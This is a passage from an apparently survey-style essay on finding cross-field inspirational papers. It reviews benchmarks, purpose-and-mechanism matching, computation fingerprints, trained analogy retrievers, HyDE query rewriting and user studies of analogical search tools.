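Models do much better when they only have to explain a paper's value, which is easier than choosing the paper from a list of plausible alternatives. Kim and colleagues took papers that authors had credited and that the GPT-4.1 agent had ranked highly, then had GPT-4.1 explain how each could help with the core question. In 76% of 219 comparable cases, the explanation described the same relationship as the author's. That figure is probably too high, since GPT-4.1 also judged whether the explanations matched.

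Letting the agent read more than the abstract changed Recall@20 by at most 0.04. Telling it about the solution helped more. When a Gemini 3.7 Flash agent received the finished paper's title and abstract, its Recall@20 on core questions rose from 0.39 to 0.50. Not knowing what to look for seems to limit the agents more than misunderstanding what they read.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inspire*, found a similar pattern with newer models on 476 computer science problems. They count a paper as useful if the later paper that solved the problem cites it and language models judge that the solution built on it. Their measure, nDCG@10, gives each useful paper in the top ten credit for its grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), then divides the total by the best possible total. If three papers are equally useful and a list has only two of them, at ranks 2 and 5, the score is

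(1/log₂3 + 1/log₂6) / (1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂4) = 1.02 / 2.13 = 0.48

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.284 out of 1. It would have scored 0.386 if it had put the papers it chose in the best order, and 0.480 if it had also chosen the most useful papers that its searches returned. Its searches account for 0.520 of the shortfall from a perfect score, its ordering for 0.102 and its choice of papers for 0.094. A perfect score may be unrealistic, because a problem can have several good solutions and the answer key covers only one.

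Training can fix part of the search problem. Ding and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on records of successful searches for earlier problems. Its score on new problems rose from 0.082 to 0.166, and the share of problems for which it found no useful papers fell from 56% to 29%.

### What counts as an inspiration

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines an inspiration as a piece of knowledge that combines with the research background to produce a hypothesis. Its example is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, where the background is multi-layer logistic regression and the inspiration is the chain rule from calculus. A language model reads each finished paper, picks out the cited works that supplied the inspirations, and checks that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient.

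This is narrower than the standard the authors used for Kim and colleagues. They often credited a paper for a technique they adapted, but also for evidence that a direction was promising or for a limitation they wanted to overcome. A paper that persuaded someone to start a project might not supply any part of the final hypothesis.

The benchmark covers 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, making it much broader than the tests confined to computer science. But each model chooses from only 75 candidates, including the right answers, so the benchmark tests only recognition. GPT-4o found 45.65% of the inspirations when it could keep three papers. Liu and colleagues call this surprising because they expect an inspiration to have no known connection to the question.

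The choice of wrong answers makes the result less surprising. A third of them are works the paper cites or works with similar titles, a third come from the same discipline, and a third come from other disciplines. GPT-4o chose about 10% of the first group, 0.5% of the second and 0.1% of the third. A model that discarded the second and third groups and guessed among the remaining candidates would find about 11% of the inspirations, compared with 4% from guessing among all 75 candidates.

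Discarding distant papers raises a model's score here, but it would exclude the traffic paper. In a sample of 100 retrieval errors, Liu and colleagues attributed 56% to judging papers by overlap in titles or abstracts, and 23% to missing useful papers from other disciplines that used different terms.

*MIR* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) searches for earlier work whose methods can inspire a solution to a stated problem. It identifies inspirations by the purpose of a citation, for example using or extending an earlier method. Training an embedding model on a network of these citations raised Recall@3 by 5.4 percentage points over strong baselines, and reranking with a language model added another 4.5. Citations may therefore be better training data when sorted by purpose than when all are treated equally, as in SPECTER2.

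*HyBIRD* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a retriever trained this way has a Recall@3 of about 60% on the MIR benchmark. That is far above any of Kim and colleagues' results, but the MIR collection has only about 4,700 papers. MIR's definition of inspiration would also miss much of what authors value. Even among the credited papers that a project's own paper cited, only 46.2% for core questions and 34.0% for subfield questions had citations labelled as using or extending the earlier work.

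Authors also disagree with language models that reconstruct a project's origins from the finished paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the full text and bibliography of each paper, but it suggested only 32.2% of the papers that authors credited for core questions. Liu and colleagues asked five doctoral students to check similar reconstructions for 62 papers, and the students found no major problem in 91.9% of them. An outsider can check whether a reconstruction fits the published paper, but only the authors know whether the project developed that way.

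### How reliable are the authors?

Authors made their judgments after finishing their projects, when they knew which ideas had worked. A paper that seems obviously helpful in hindsight might have meant little to them at the start. More than 100 of the 207 papers had won awards or prominent conference slots, so the benchmark provides little evidence about projects that failed, perhaps because their authors never found the right paper.

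The drafts may also have influenced the answers. Gemini was given the solution before it wrote the questions, and Kim and colleagues later reworded 14.5% of them to remove hints about the solution or wording that treated the work as complete. The review form for subfield questions showed some papers already marked as helpful, which probably made authors more likely to leave them that way. Each project averaged about 56 judgments, and the recruitment page estimated 20 minutes for the whole review. That allows about 20 seconds per judgment, and less once revising questions and writing explanations are included.

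Nobody knows the highest score a system could achieve on this test. Kim and colleagues compared the choices of three authors of a single paper. The coauthors identified 43–60% of the papers the first author had credited, and 84–88% of the papers they chose were also among the first author's. That is an overlap of about 40–55%, well within the range Saracevic found in earlier studies of relevance. The best retriever's Recall@5 is only 0.24, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that there is room for improvement. However, the retriever had to search 191,000 papers, while the coauthors knew the solution and were presumably choosing from a short list. If people who worked on the same project agree on only about half of the helpful papers, a perfect score may be impossible without learning one author's personal preferences.

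Author testimony, like reference lists, can miss helpful papers that the author never found. The candidate lists fill only part of this gap, because almost every paper on them was either in the project's bibliography or similar enough to the question for a search to find. The traffic paper would probably be in neither group.

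## Matching papers by the structure of their problems

A retriever that compares whole abstracts mostly compares subjects, because most of the words in an abstract concern its subject. It might find the traffic paper more easily by comparing something else. Designers have tried comparing only some parts of each paper, rewriting papers before comparing them, and training retrievers on ideas that had already moved between fields.

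### Purpose and mechanism

Structure-mapping theory requires a list of objects and relations, which takes too long to write out for every paper. *SOLVENT* (Chan, Chang and colleagues, 2018) mentions an estimate of 40 to 100 hours to do this for a single biological system. In its alternative, a person spends about a minute reading the abstract and highlighting the words that give the background, purpose, mechanism and findings.

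In the traffic paper, the background is road congestion, the purpose is to keep cars moving when a motorway fills up, and the mechanism is a traffic light that lets a few cars on at a time. Software averages the embeddings of the words in each part, giving rarer words more weight. It then compares the purposes of two papers, and separately their mechanisms. If the purposes have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the mechanisms 0.6, the pair scores 0.7, the average of the two, however different the papers' backgrounds are.

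Chan and colleagues first tried this on 50 papers from a conference on social computing. A member of the team looked for analogies among the 1,225 possible pairs and found 259, or 21%. The table shows what share of each method's highest-ranked pairs were known analogies.

| What the software compares | Top 1% of pairs | Top 5% | Top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole abstracts | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
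| Purpose and mechanism | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Mechanism only | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Purpose only | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The top 1% is 12 pairs, so 0.92 means that 11 of them were analogies and 0.67 means that eight were. Comparing whole abstracts missed, for example, a pair of papers in which one describes a system where an online community sorts its own ideas and the other describes a system where freelance workers rate each other. Both systems get the members of a group to do the sorting.

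The last row matters most to the hospital researcher, who knows her purpose and is looking for a mechanism. Matching on purpose alone did worse than matching on whole abstracts at the top of the list and about the same further down. But the test may have put purpose-only matching at a disadvantage, because sharing both a purpose and a mechanism was one of the main ways a pair could count as an analogy.

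A second study involved mechanical engineers who make structures by stretching and folding polymers. They had spent about a year searching other fields for related work. Two members of Chan and colleagues' team highlighted 90 papers from materials science, civil engineering and aerospace engineering, though neither was trained in those fields. The engineers' lead doctoral student then judged 53 matches without knowing which method had produced each one. She found seven both useful and new to her, including one on how steel beams fail that might suggest new mathematical models for the polymers.

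Five of the seven came from the two methods that use mechanisms, and two came from whole abstracts. This is weaker evidence for using mechanisms than it looks. Each method contributed 20 papers, so the two mechanism methods together contributed between 20 and 40 different papers, depending on overlap. Their success rate was therefore between 12.5% and 25%, compared with 10% for whole abstracts. These results also rest on one person's opinion of one search.

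Chan and colleagues also paid people without research experience to highlight the social computing papers. Two professional writers agreed with the researchers on 78% of the words, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk agreed on 59%. With either group's highlighting, matching on purpose and mechanism still put ten analogies in the top 12 pairs. Chan and colleagues estimated that highlighting 10,000 papers would take 166 to 500 hours. Language models can now do this kind of work, but even their highlights keep the author's words, so the purpose of the traffic paper is still about cars and motorways.

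### Descriptions without field words or method names

*Same Problem, Different Field* replaces the words as well. Kulikowski has a language model describe what each paper computes, without naming its field or any standard method. If a paper uses PageRank, for example, the description has to spell out the mathematics, a random walk on a network. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model reads a paper once and writes a description of about a hundred words, which covers the objects involved, the quantity to estimate and the form of the calculation.
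2. In the same pass, it assigns labels from fixed lists, such as the kind of data and the kind of problem. The description and labels together are the paper's fingerprint.
3. An ordinary word-matching search finds pairs of papers from different fields with similar fingerprints.
4. A filter removes pairs with too few labels in common.
5. A person checks whether the remaining pairs really solve the same problem.

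The main example comes from pharmacokinetics, the study of how drugs move through the body. Patients clear a drug at different rates. Doctors who set doses need to know how those rates vary across the population, but they have only a few noisy blood measurements per patient. One paper on this problem has an abstract about modelling drugs in populations, but its fingerprint describes estimating an unknown distribution of hidden quantities, one set per "entity", from noisy observations. Papers in machine learning, astronomy and nuclear physics have similar fingerprints because they estimate the same kind of distribution from other data.

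Kulikowski checked the match by replacing the pharmacologists' specialised program with about 60 lines of standard code. On the program's example data from 20 patients, the two estimates of typical drug clearance were 3.90 and 4.00 litres per hour, and the other estimates differed by up to 8%. This shows that the two fields' methods are close enough to exchange, but not that the search discovered the match. Kulikowski had already traced the match through citations and deliberately included the paper in the test collection.

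That collection has 109 papers from 18 families of methods, each family used in several fields. Of the 5,812 pairs of papers from different fields, 210 are "twins" from the same family. The score is average precision over a single ranking of all these pairs. A random order would score about 0.04.

| Text compared | Word matching | SPECTER |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.222 | 0.095 |
| Description | 0.513 | 0.300 |
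| Whole fingerprint | 0.557 | 0.334 |

SPECTER, an embedding model trained on citations, does worse than simple word matching on every kind of text. Three other embeddings built for scientific papers also do worse than word matching on abstracts. The descriptions improve all eight similarity measures that Kulikowski tried, so the text matters more here than the measure. The labels improve the ranking only slightly, from 0.513 to 0.557, and that gain could be due to chance.

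Describing each paper's calculation improved word matching more than removing the field's vocabulary did. With descriptions from a different language model, the word-matching score rose from 0.222 to 0.314 when the descriptions kept field words, and to 0.352 when they didn't. Removing field words made a larger difference for SPECTER, raising its score from 0.151 to 0.255.

### Changing the field or the calculation

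The fingerprints might still contain some disguised trace of the field. To test this, Kulikowski had a language model rewrite each of ten papers twice. One version moved the paper to a different field but kept the calculation, and the other kept the field but changed the calculation. If the fingerprints are good, the first version's should be similar to the original paper's fingerprint, and the second version's should differ from it.

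The average similarity between the old and new fingerprints was 0.72 when only the field changed and 0.46 when only the calculation changed. For abstracts, the figures were 0.50 and 0.55. The contrast was in the expected direction for eight of the ten papers. The sample is small, and the new versions and the fingerprints were written by models from the same family, whose similar tendencies may make the test easier. Still, the results are direct evidence that the fingerprints mostly reflect the calculation.

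### Short lists and long lists

The filter lets a user choose between a long list with many mistakes and a short one that misses most of the twins. It looks at four of the labels and requires some number of them to match. Starting from the 1,000 most similar pairs in the test collection, it gives these results:

| Labels that must match | Pairs left (approximate) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
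| None | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| At least 2 | 516 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| At least 3 | 160 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| All 4 | 33 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

A researcher with an hour to spare would probably prefer the last list, where 31 of 33 pairs are correct. But it leaves out 179 of the 210 twins, and she can't tell whether the one she needs is among them.

Labels work as a filter only if the model gives the same label to papers that belong together. Claude Haiku, a cheap model, did this better than the more capable Claude Opus, which drew finer distinctions and so gave different labels to papers from the same family. Gick and Holyoak found something similar with the general's and the doctor's problems, which match best when their descriptions leave out some detail. Opus's distinctions may still have been correct, since Kulikowski deliberately defined the families broadly.

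### The trial on 501 papers

In the test collection, 92 of the 109 papers have a twin, probably a far higher share than among papers in general. Kulikowski therefore added 392 other papers and ranked 82,786 pairs of papers from different fields. Of the known twins, 62% were in the top 1,000, compared with 23% when the search used abstracts. The filter can't recover the other 38%, because it works only on the pairs the search returns.

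A test of whether the search found anything new excluded every pair made up of two papers from the original collection. Three language models judged the top 30 remaining pairs and 30 random pairs from their abstracts, with no labels showing which pairs were random. By majority vote, they accepted eight of the top 30 and none of the random pairs.

Random pairs are easy to reject, so this comparison shows that the ranking beats chance but not how much better it is than an ordinary search. Some of the accepted pairs are less surprising than the pharmacokinetics example. The highest-ranked one matches two papers on estimating position or orientation, one of them about spacecraft, and another matches two papers on forecasting share prices. None of the accepted pairs ranked below 20th.

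The method also needs papers with a computational structure. The model found none in 80 of the 501, so the method skipped them. A hospital paper that models patients as a queue would get a useful fingerprint, but one that reports interviews with nurses probably wouldn't, even if the nurses described the same bottleneck.

### Learning from ideas that have already moved

Jung and colleagues leave the papers as they are and instead train the retriever on cases in which an author used an idea from another topic. Each case has to meet the definition of an analogy described earlier, with at least two matching objects and one shared relation.

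The diffusion model example barely meets this requirement. The complicated data distribution corresponds to a physical system's initial equilibrium state, and the simple distribution to its final one. The shared relation is "converts", because both papers describe one thing turning into another. A recipe that converts dough into bread has the same structure, so ruling out irrelevant matches depends mostly on the further requirement that the idea be useful. Other pairs match more closely. In one, four objects and three relations correspond. A paper on completing a partly filled Latin square, a grid in which no symbol repeats in any row or column, draws on a paper about colouring the points of a network when some already have colours.

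To find such pairs, Jung and colleagues start from papers published between 2010 and 2025 in 26 fields and list the works those papers cite that share no topic with them. A language model reads both abstracts and the sentences around the citation. It rejects about 91% of the pairs, mostly because the author cited the other work only as background. A second model checks that the author used the cited work's idea. A third writes a short question that states the problem without hinting at the solution, and rates how well the cited paper could help solve it. This produced 10,573 pairs for training and 1,300 questions for testing.

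Each test question comes with the right paper and 150 distractors. Ordinary retrievers ranked these distractors highly for the question, but a language model rated them as no help. A third of them share a topic with the paper that posed the problem, and another third share a topic only with the right paper. A retriever therefore can't succeed just by favoring or avoiding papers on the question's topic.

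| System | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| SPECTER2 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| BM25 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gemini Embedding | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| The same model after training | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| The same model after training | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Language-model reranker | 0.58 | 0.81 |

No existing retriever scored above 0.26. The reranker, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, picks the best papers from small groups, compares the winners and scores the last ten separately. It costs about seven cents per question, but it can only choose from papers already on the list.

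Training works by making the question more similar to the right paper than to the distractors. For each question, the loss is

loss = −ln(e^(s / T) / sum of e^(sᵢ / T))

Here s is the cosine similarity between the question and the right paper, and the sum covers that paper and all the distractors. T is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity affect the fraction. If T is 0.1, the right paper's similarity is 0.5, and a single distractor's is 0.6, then the fraction is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two similarities, the fraction rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

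SPECTER's training also pulls some papers together and pushes others apart, but a shared topic is usually a good clue to the right answer in its examples, whereas here it is a bad one. When Jung and colleagues trained the same retrievers on an equal number of SPECTER's examples, the scores fell slightly.

### What the trained retrievers may have learned

The distractors in the training set came from the same ordinary retrievers as those in the test, so a model could score well by learning to avoid papers that such retrievers rank highly. Jung and colleagues also trained the models with papers that belonged to other questions in place of the selected distractors. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which started at 0.17, then reached 0.49 instead of 0.69, so more than half of the gain doesn't depend on those distractors.

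The gain also carries over to other material. The same model's score on health questions rose from 0.18 to 0.71, even though it had no training examples from the health sciences. It also improved on a test of finding stories with the same plot in different settings, and on a test using real questions from online forums. In one of these, a user asked whether wind is just nitrogen particles moving in one direction. The helpful document was an article on Brownian motion, the random jostling of particles, because wind is a slight drift on top of that jostling. The trained retriever ranked the article first, while the best of the untrained and differently trained versions ranked it 636th.

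These results make it likely that the retrievers learned something general about how ideas transfer. Jung and colleagues didn't test whether the retrievers got worse at ordinary topic searches, so adding one to an assistant would be safer than replacing the existing retriever.

### Labels made by language models

The reranker's 0.81 looks far better than the results on ScholarCatalyst, where strong models did poorly at identifying the papers that authors had credited. The labels may explain much of the difference. Jung and colleagues used language models to label which papers were useful, then tested whether another language model could find them. Language models' judgments may match each other more closely than they would match those of a researcher who had tried the ideas.

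A member of Jung's team checked 100 of the models' decisions and agreed with 92% to 96% of them, depending on the task. About half the answers in each task were yes, so guessing would give about 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84 for the task with 92% agreement. That is high, but the checker often saw the model's proposed analogy, which could have made a weak case look convincing.

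Also, the models saw the proposed analogy when they rated a right answer but not when they rated a distractor. A paper whose value becomes clear only after someone explains the analogy could therefore be used as a distractor, and training would then push it away from the question it could have answered.

Some of the right answers aren't really analogies, either. One question is how personal and social factors affect social entrepreneurs in Pakistan, and the right answer is a well-known theory of how social relations shape economic behaviour, which is a general theory applied to a particular case. Another question is how to get genetic sequences for cotton flowers, and the right answer is a paper that did much the same for a fish. Both answers are useful, but they require a much smaller leap than the one from motorways to hospitals. About 80% of the right answers come from a different field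 than the question, and 45% come from a different broad domain, such as the physical sciences rather than the social sciences.

All the right answers are works that somebody cited, so the training set contains only connections that someone has already made. The hospital researcher, however, needs one that nobody in her field has made yet. The health sciences result is encouraging because the retriever found links involving a domain that was missing from its training, but it gives little evidence about whether the retriever can find ideas that no author has thought to borrow.

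### Rewriting the question

A designer can also change the question instead of the papers or the retriever. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced a way to do this, called HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. A language model writes a hypothetical document that answers the question, and the retriever looks for real documents with similar embeddings. If the model writes several, the system averages their embeddings. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) describes the advantage as comparing documents with documents instead of questions with documents.

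The invented document can contain false details, but Gao and colleagues expect the embedding to filter them out because it is too compressed to keep everything. For the hospital researcher, the model might write a passage about limiting arrivals to keep density below a critical level. The passage would share more words with the traffic paper than her question does, even if every number in it were wrong.

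Two recent tests of HyDE gave opposite results, though the tests differ in almost every respect. In Jung and colleagues' test, HyDE raised BM25's Recall@10 from 0.16 to 0.44. Kim and colleagues tried it on 50 of ScholarCatalyst's core questions, and Recall@20 fell from 0.40 to 0.23.

| | Jung and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | BM25 | Gemini Embedding 2 |
| Question | About 20 words | A paragraph |
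| Right answers | One cited paper on another topic | About three papers that the author credited, on any topic |
| Candidates | 151 | About 191,000 |
| Model that writes the text | GLM-5.3 | GPT-4.1 |
| Instruction | Answer the question | Imagine earlier papers that don't answer it |
| Original question | Stays in the search | Not mentioned as part of the search |

The choice of retriever explains part of the difference. BM25 can't find a paper that shares no words with the question, so correctly guessing a few of the paper's words helps a great deal. Jung and colleagues also tested HyDE with Gemini Embedding on the same questions and candidates. Gemini Embedding was well ahead of BM25 on the original questions, but BM25 was ahead after HyDE rewrote them. HyDE therefore helped word matching more than it helped embeddings.

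But a smaller benefit doesn't explain why Kim and colleagues' results got so much worse. The instruction is a more likely cause. Jung and colleagues asked the language model for a passage that answers the question, and one of their examples shows why this works. The question was how to capture the relationships between stress at work and job satisfaction without unnecessary connections. BM25 ranked the right paper, on a statistical method for choosing between network models, 148th out of 151. Six of the eight invented passages named that method, and BM25 then ranked the paper first. The language model had already supplied the connection between the fields, so BM25 only had to match the name.

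Kim and colleagues told the model to imagine five earlier papers from different angles instead of answering the question. At least one had to come from a neighbouring field and use that field's vocabulary. This resembles what the hospital researcher wants, but searching with five different guesses may return real papers that have nothing to do with her problem. Dropping the original question could make this worse. Kim and colleagues also tried two kinds of rewriting that kept the full question and added to it, and these changed recall by no more than 0.05 in either direction.

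Jung and colleagues' choice of candidate papers also gave HyDE an advantage in their test. They chose distractors that resembled the original question, so rewriting the question made it less similar to many of them. They did not add papers that resembled the invented passages, but a full collection contains plenty of those, and they would compete with the right answer for a place in the top ten.

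Memory may also have helped GLM-5.3. It is a 2026 model, so its training data could include the published papers that solved Jung and colleagues' problems, whereas GPT-4.1's training data ends before any of Kim and colleagues' projects appeared. If a solution is in a model's training data, the answer it seems to invent is partly recalled, and recall would not help someone with a new problem.

No single explanation is certain, because the two teams changed many things at once. Testing both instructions with both retrievers on the same questions would resolve much of the uncertainty. For now, the results support asking the model for possible answers, keeping the original question in the search, and using a word-matching retriever alongside the embeddings. HyDE's score of 0.44 was still well below the trained retrievers' 0.70.

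*Bridging the Question-Answer Gap in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that HyDE also needs an extra call to a language model for every question, and that it may struggle in specialised areas where the model knows too little to write a plausible answer. The paper instead proposes having a model write questions for each passage in advance and storing their embeddings. The traffic paper could then be indexed under a question such as "How can we stop a flow from collapsing when too many arrive at once?" But the model would have to phrase the question that generally. If it wrote "How can we reduce motorway congestion?", the question would not help the hospital researcher find the paper.

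### False analogies

Matching by structure can mistakenly pair two problems that have similar descriptions even though the solution to one wouldn't work for the other. According to the three judges in Kulikowski's trial, most of the top 30 new pairs were mistakes of this kind. The papers typically shared a general approach but not a calculation, so code from one couldn't be reused for the other.

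The boundary isn't always clear. For the same reason, the judges also rejected three of the 23 known twins that appeared near the top of the full ranking. Kulikowski had put those papers in one family because their methods were interchangeable. Either the judges missed this when reading the abstracts, or the families were too broad.

Even when a trained retriever succeeded, most of its list would be false analogies. Each question in Jung and colleagues' test has one right answer, so a top ten that includes it also includes nine papers that a model rated unhelpful. The reranker's first choice was wrong for 42% of the questions. Some of the papers counted as wrong may still be useful, but a researcher would have to read them to find out.

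The abstract may not include the detail that decides whether two papers match, and a system can't compare details that aren't in the text. The polymer engineers told Chan and colleagues that they needed to know how a material responds to particular loads, which authors often leave out. Similarly, someone writing an abstract about traffic lights on slip roads has no reason to mention that cars can safely wait, because every traffic engineer knows it.

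An assistant could reduce the risk by listing the correspondences it relies on and the conditions under which the solution works. If the borrowed method is a calculation, the researcher can then test it on data where she already knows the answer, as Kulikowski did with the drug program. The hospital researcher could simulate her department with and without a limit on arrivals, but she would discover the false part of the analogy only if the simulation included patients who can't wait.

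## Experiments with people who are shown distant ideas

A search system that finds the traffic paper helps the hospital researcher only if she uses it. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students ignored a useful story until someone told them it was relevant. Several teams have since tested whether people have better ideas when software chooses what to show them, first with product designs and then with research papers.

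### Redesigning everyday products

Hope, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining*, asked 38 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to redesign products such as a phone case that also charges the phone. The workers spent one minute on the problem, then saw 12 other products and had six more minutes to work. Everyone did this three times, each time with a different product and a different way of choosing the 12 examples.

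One method chose products with a similar purpose to the original and mechanisms as different from one another as possible. A second chose products that shared distinctive words with the original, and the third chose products at random. For the phone case, word matching mostly found other phone cases and batteries. Purpose matching found a suit that generates electricity from the wearer's movements, and one worker who saw it proposed a phone case that also generates electricity from movement.

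Five graduate students judged the resulting 749 ideas. A good idea had to use a different mechanism from the original product, serve the same purpose and be possible with existing technology. The table covers the nine products that appeared with all three kinds of examples.

| How the software chose examples | Good according to at least two judges | Good according to at least three |
|---|---|---|
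| Similar purpose, different mechanisms | 46% | 38% |
| At random | 37% | 22% |
| Similar words | 30% | 21% |

Hope and colleagues also estimated the effect after allowing for differences between people and between products. With purpose matching, an idea had a 56% chance of being rated good by at least three judges, compared with 16% with word matching and 14% with random examples. The benefit is much more certain than its size, because the 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from 36% to 75%.

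The definition of a good idea somewhat favored purpose matching, because the software looked for varied mechanisms and the judges accepted only ideas with a new mechanism. They rejected even clever improvements to the original mechanism. Word matching did no better than chance. The experiment had no group that worked without examples, so it can't show whether either kind of matching was better than giving people no examples.

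### Choosing which details to keep

*Analogy Mining for Specific Design Needs* (Gilon, Lifshitz Assaf and colleagues, 2017) describes a search tool for designers who care about only one of the several purposes a product usually has. Suppose a designer wants a soap dish to fit bars of different sizes. She selects the sentence about size, drops irrelevant words and replaces "soap" with a broader category, such as "personal product". The software also replaces specific terms with broader categories in 8,500 product descriptions. Because "knife" also becomes "personal product", the search can find a holder that takes knives of any size.

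The team tested four search methods on ten design needs and rated ten results per method for each need. The raters didn't know which method had found which product. The new tool's results were about as relevant as those from two methods that matched words, and they came from more distant kinds of product. This is evidence of better search, but the study didn't test whether the tool leads to better ideas, because nobody designed anything with the results.

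The ratings also show that distant material is often disappointing because it tends to be less relevant. When the software compared whole descriptions, the correlation between distance and relevance was −0.36. With the new tool it was −0.09, which could easily be chance. A search can therefore be designed to avoid the usual trade-off between distance and relevance.

*Scaling up analogical innovation with crowds and AI* (Kittur, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reviews both studies, along with earlier ones that split the work between groups of people. One group restated a problem in general terms, another searched for inspirations, and a third used them to solve the original problem. People given inspirations found this way produced more creative ideas than those in the comparison groups.

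In one of these studies, people had to design a chair for a kindergarten. Searching for things that are "safe" returned safety ideas unrelated to chairs. Searching for things that don't tip over turned up toys that right themselves and led to better chairs. Kittur and colleagues conclude that searches work best when the domain is abstract and the constraints stay concrete. The hospital researcher would therefore drop "hospital" from her search but keep the condition that some arrivals can't wait.

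Kittur and colleagues say that purpose matching produced about twice as many good ideas as the alternatives in the phone-case experiment. The counts support this, with 105 good ideas against 54 and 49 when two judges had to agree. But people also had more ideas in total with purpose matching, so the percentages in the table are a fairer comparison. The review also leaves open how much expertise people need. Adapting a method from another science may take years of training, unlike picturing a chair tipping over.

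### Researchers working on their own problems

Kang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Scientific Creativity with an Analogical Search Engine*, tested purpose matching with scientists, using a search engine that covered 1.7 million papers. They recruited eight graduate researchers in engineering and similar fields, but the engine had too few papers for two of them, which left six.

Each participant read the titles and abstracts of about 45 papers, thinking aloud and trying to come up with ideas for their own research. Two-thirds of the papers came from the analogical engine and the rest from BM25, in random order and without labels. Two coders then classified 250 responses, also without knowing where each paper came from.

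| Result of reading the paper | Analogical search | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| An idea that needed substantial adaptation | 53 (32%) | 10 (12%) |
| An idea that the researcher could apply fairly directly | 3 (2%) | 16 (19%) |
| Either kind of idea | 56 (34%) | 26 (31%) |

One participant wanted to move heat through semiconductors more efficiently. A paper found by BM25 keyword search, on heat flow between metal surfaces, gave him techniques he could apply directly. A paper found by analogy, on cooling fins for much larger devices, made him think of designing nanoscale fins that would turn the heat into mechanical energy.

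Kang and colleagues emphasise the first row of the table, where analogical search did almost three times as well, but the totals in the last row are nearly the same. Analogical search changed the kind of idea people had much more than how often they had one.

The first row may also exaggerate the difference. To decide whether an idea needed substantial adaptation, the coders looked for signs that the researcher found the field unfamiliar, which favours papers from unfamiliar fields. The team had also removed obviously irrelevant papers by hand from the analogical results, about a quarter of those they checked, but not from the BM25 results. When participants rated whether each paper could be useful to them, they rated the BM25 papers higher.

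### Why partial matches led to ideas

Kang and colleagues also classified how well each paper matched the researcher's problem. A full match shared the problem's general goal and its details. A partial match shared the general goal, such as transferring heat, but differed in a detail such as scale or material.

Full matches from BM25 led to a directly applicable idea 68% of the time and never to one that needed substantial adaptation, which makes sense because a method for the same problem usually works unchanged. A partial match has a goal the researcher recognises but a method that won't quite work, so she has to redesign something. A paper with no match may give her nothing to start from. One participant who was shown a paper on animal cells said he didn't know what many of the words meant.

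Among partial matches, 47% of the analogical papers led to an adapted idea, compared with 21% of the BM25 papers. Another 38% of the analogical papers led to nothing, not even useful background reading.

Partial matching can't be the whole reason that analogical search did better, because about 58% of the papers in both lists were partial matches. The statistical analysis that Kang and colleagues offer in support of this explanation actually points the other way. They scored a full match as 2, a partial match as 1 and no match as 0. Analogical papers scored 0.42 lower on average, and each extra point went with a rise of 0.21 in the chance of an adapted idea:

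−0.42 × 0.21 = −0.09

The negative result means that weaker matching led to about nine fewer adapted ideas per hundred papers for the analogical engine, which still performed better. The calculation is crude because it assumes that a full match is better than a partial one. Still, something else must have helped the analogical papers, perhaps their unfamiliar methods or the coders' definition of adaptation.

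In a follow-up, six researchers typed their own queries into an automatic version with no hand filtering. One studied how operators of nuclear power plants cope with complex tasks. When she searched for "scheduling tasks" instead of "task complexity", she found papers on how networks of computers divide up work. She said she would probably have skipped such papers elsewhere, but she saw that operators could divide up tasks in a similar way.

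Most participants searched for specific noun phrases, as they would on Google Scholar, and some couldn't see how the results related to their queries. One wondered whether anybody would make the effort outside a study. The automatic engine also gave them more irrelevant results to sort through. In a separate check of its top 20 results, 41% didn't share even the general goal, compared with 19% for BM25.

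### Unfamiliar authors and recombined papers

Another approach is to recommend people. Bridger, the system in *Bursting Scientific Filter Bubbles* (2021), describes authors separately by the tasks they work on and the methods they use. It could show the hospital researcher someone who uses her methods on different tasks, or someone who works on her tasks with different methods. It can also base the match on only some of her papers, which helps if she works on several unrelated subjects.

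In experiments, computer scientists found the work of authors recommended by Bridger more interesting and novel than the work of authors recommended by a standard relevance search. Bridger's recommended authors also came from more distant communities, as measured by publication venues, citations and coauthorship. These first reactions are promising, but people may find work interesting without going on to use it.

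*Scideator* (Radensky, Siangliulue and colleagues, 2024) also helps the researcher combine the papers. The system takes papers from the researcher, finds analogous ones and extracts purposes, mechanisms and evaluations. The researcher chooses which of these to combine, or lets the system choose, and a language model turns them into new ideas. For example, it might join the purpose of a hospital paper to the mechanism of the traffic paper and add an evaluation from a study of supermarket queues.

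Scideator then searches for earlier work on the same idea. If the idea isn't new, the system suggests replacing one component. Scideator should help people who can't see how to use a distant paper, because it spells out a possible use. But a combination may be missing from the literature because it makes no sense, and a novelty check can't distinguish it from a good idea that researchers have overlooked.

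### Are distant sources really better?

Outside the laboratory, nearby sources sometimes work better than distant ones. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources of inspiration?*, studied OpenIDEO, a website where people propose solutions to social and environmental problems. Contributors first post inspirations, then write proposals and cite the inspirations they used. Each stage lasts weeks, so people have much longer to develop an idea than the seven minutes allowed in the phone-case experiment.

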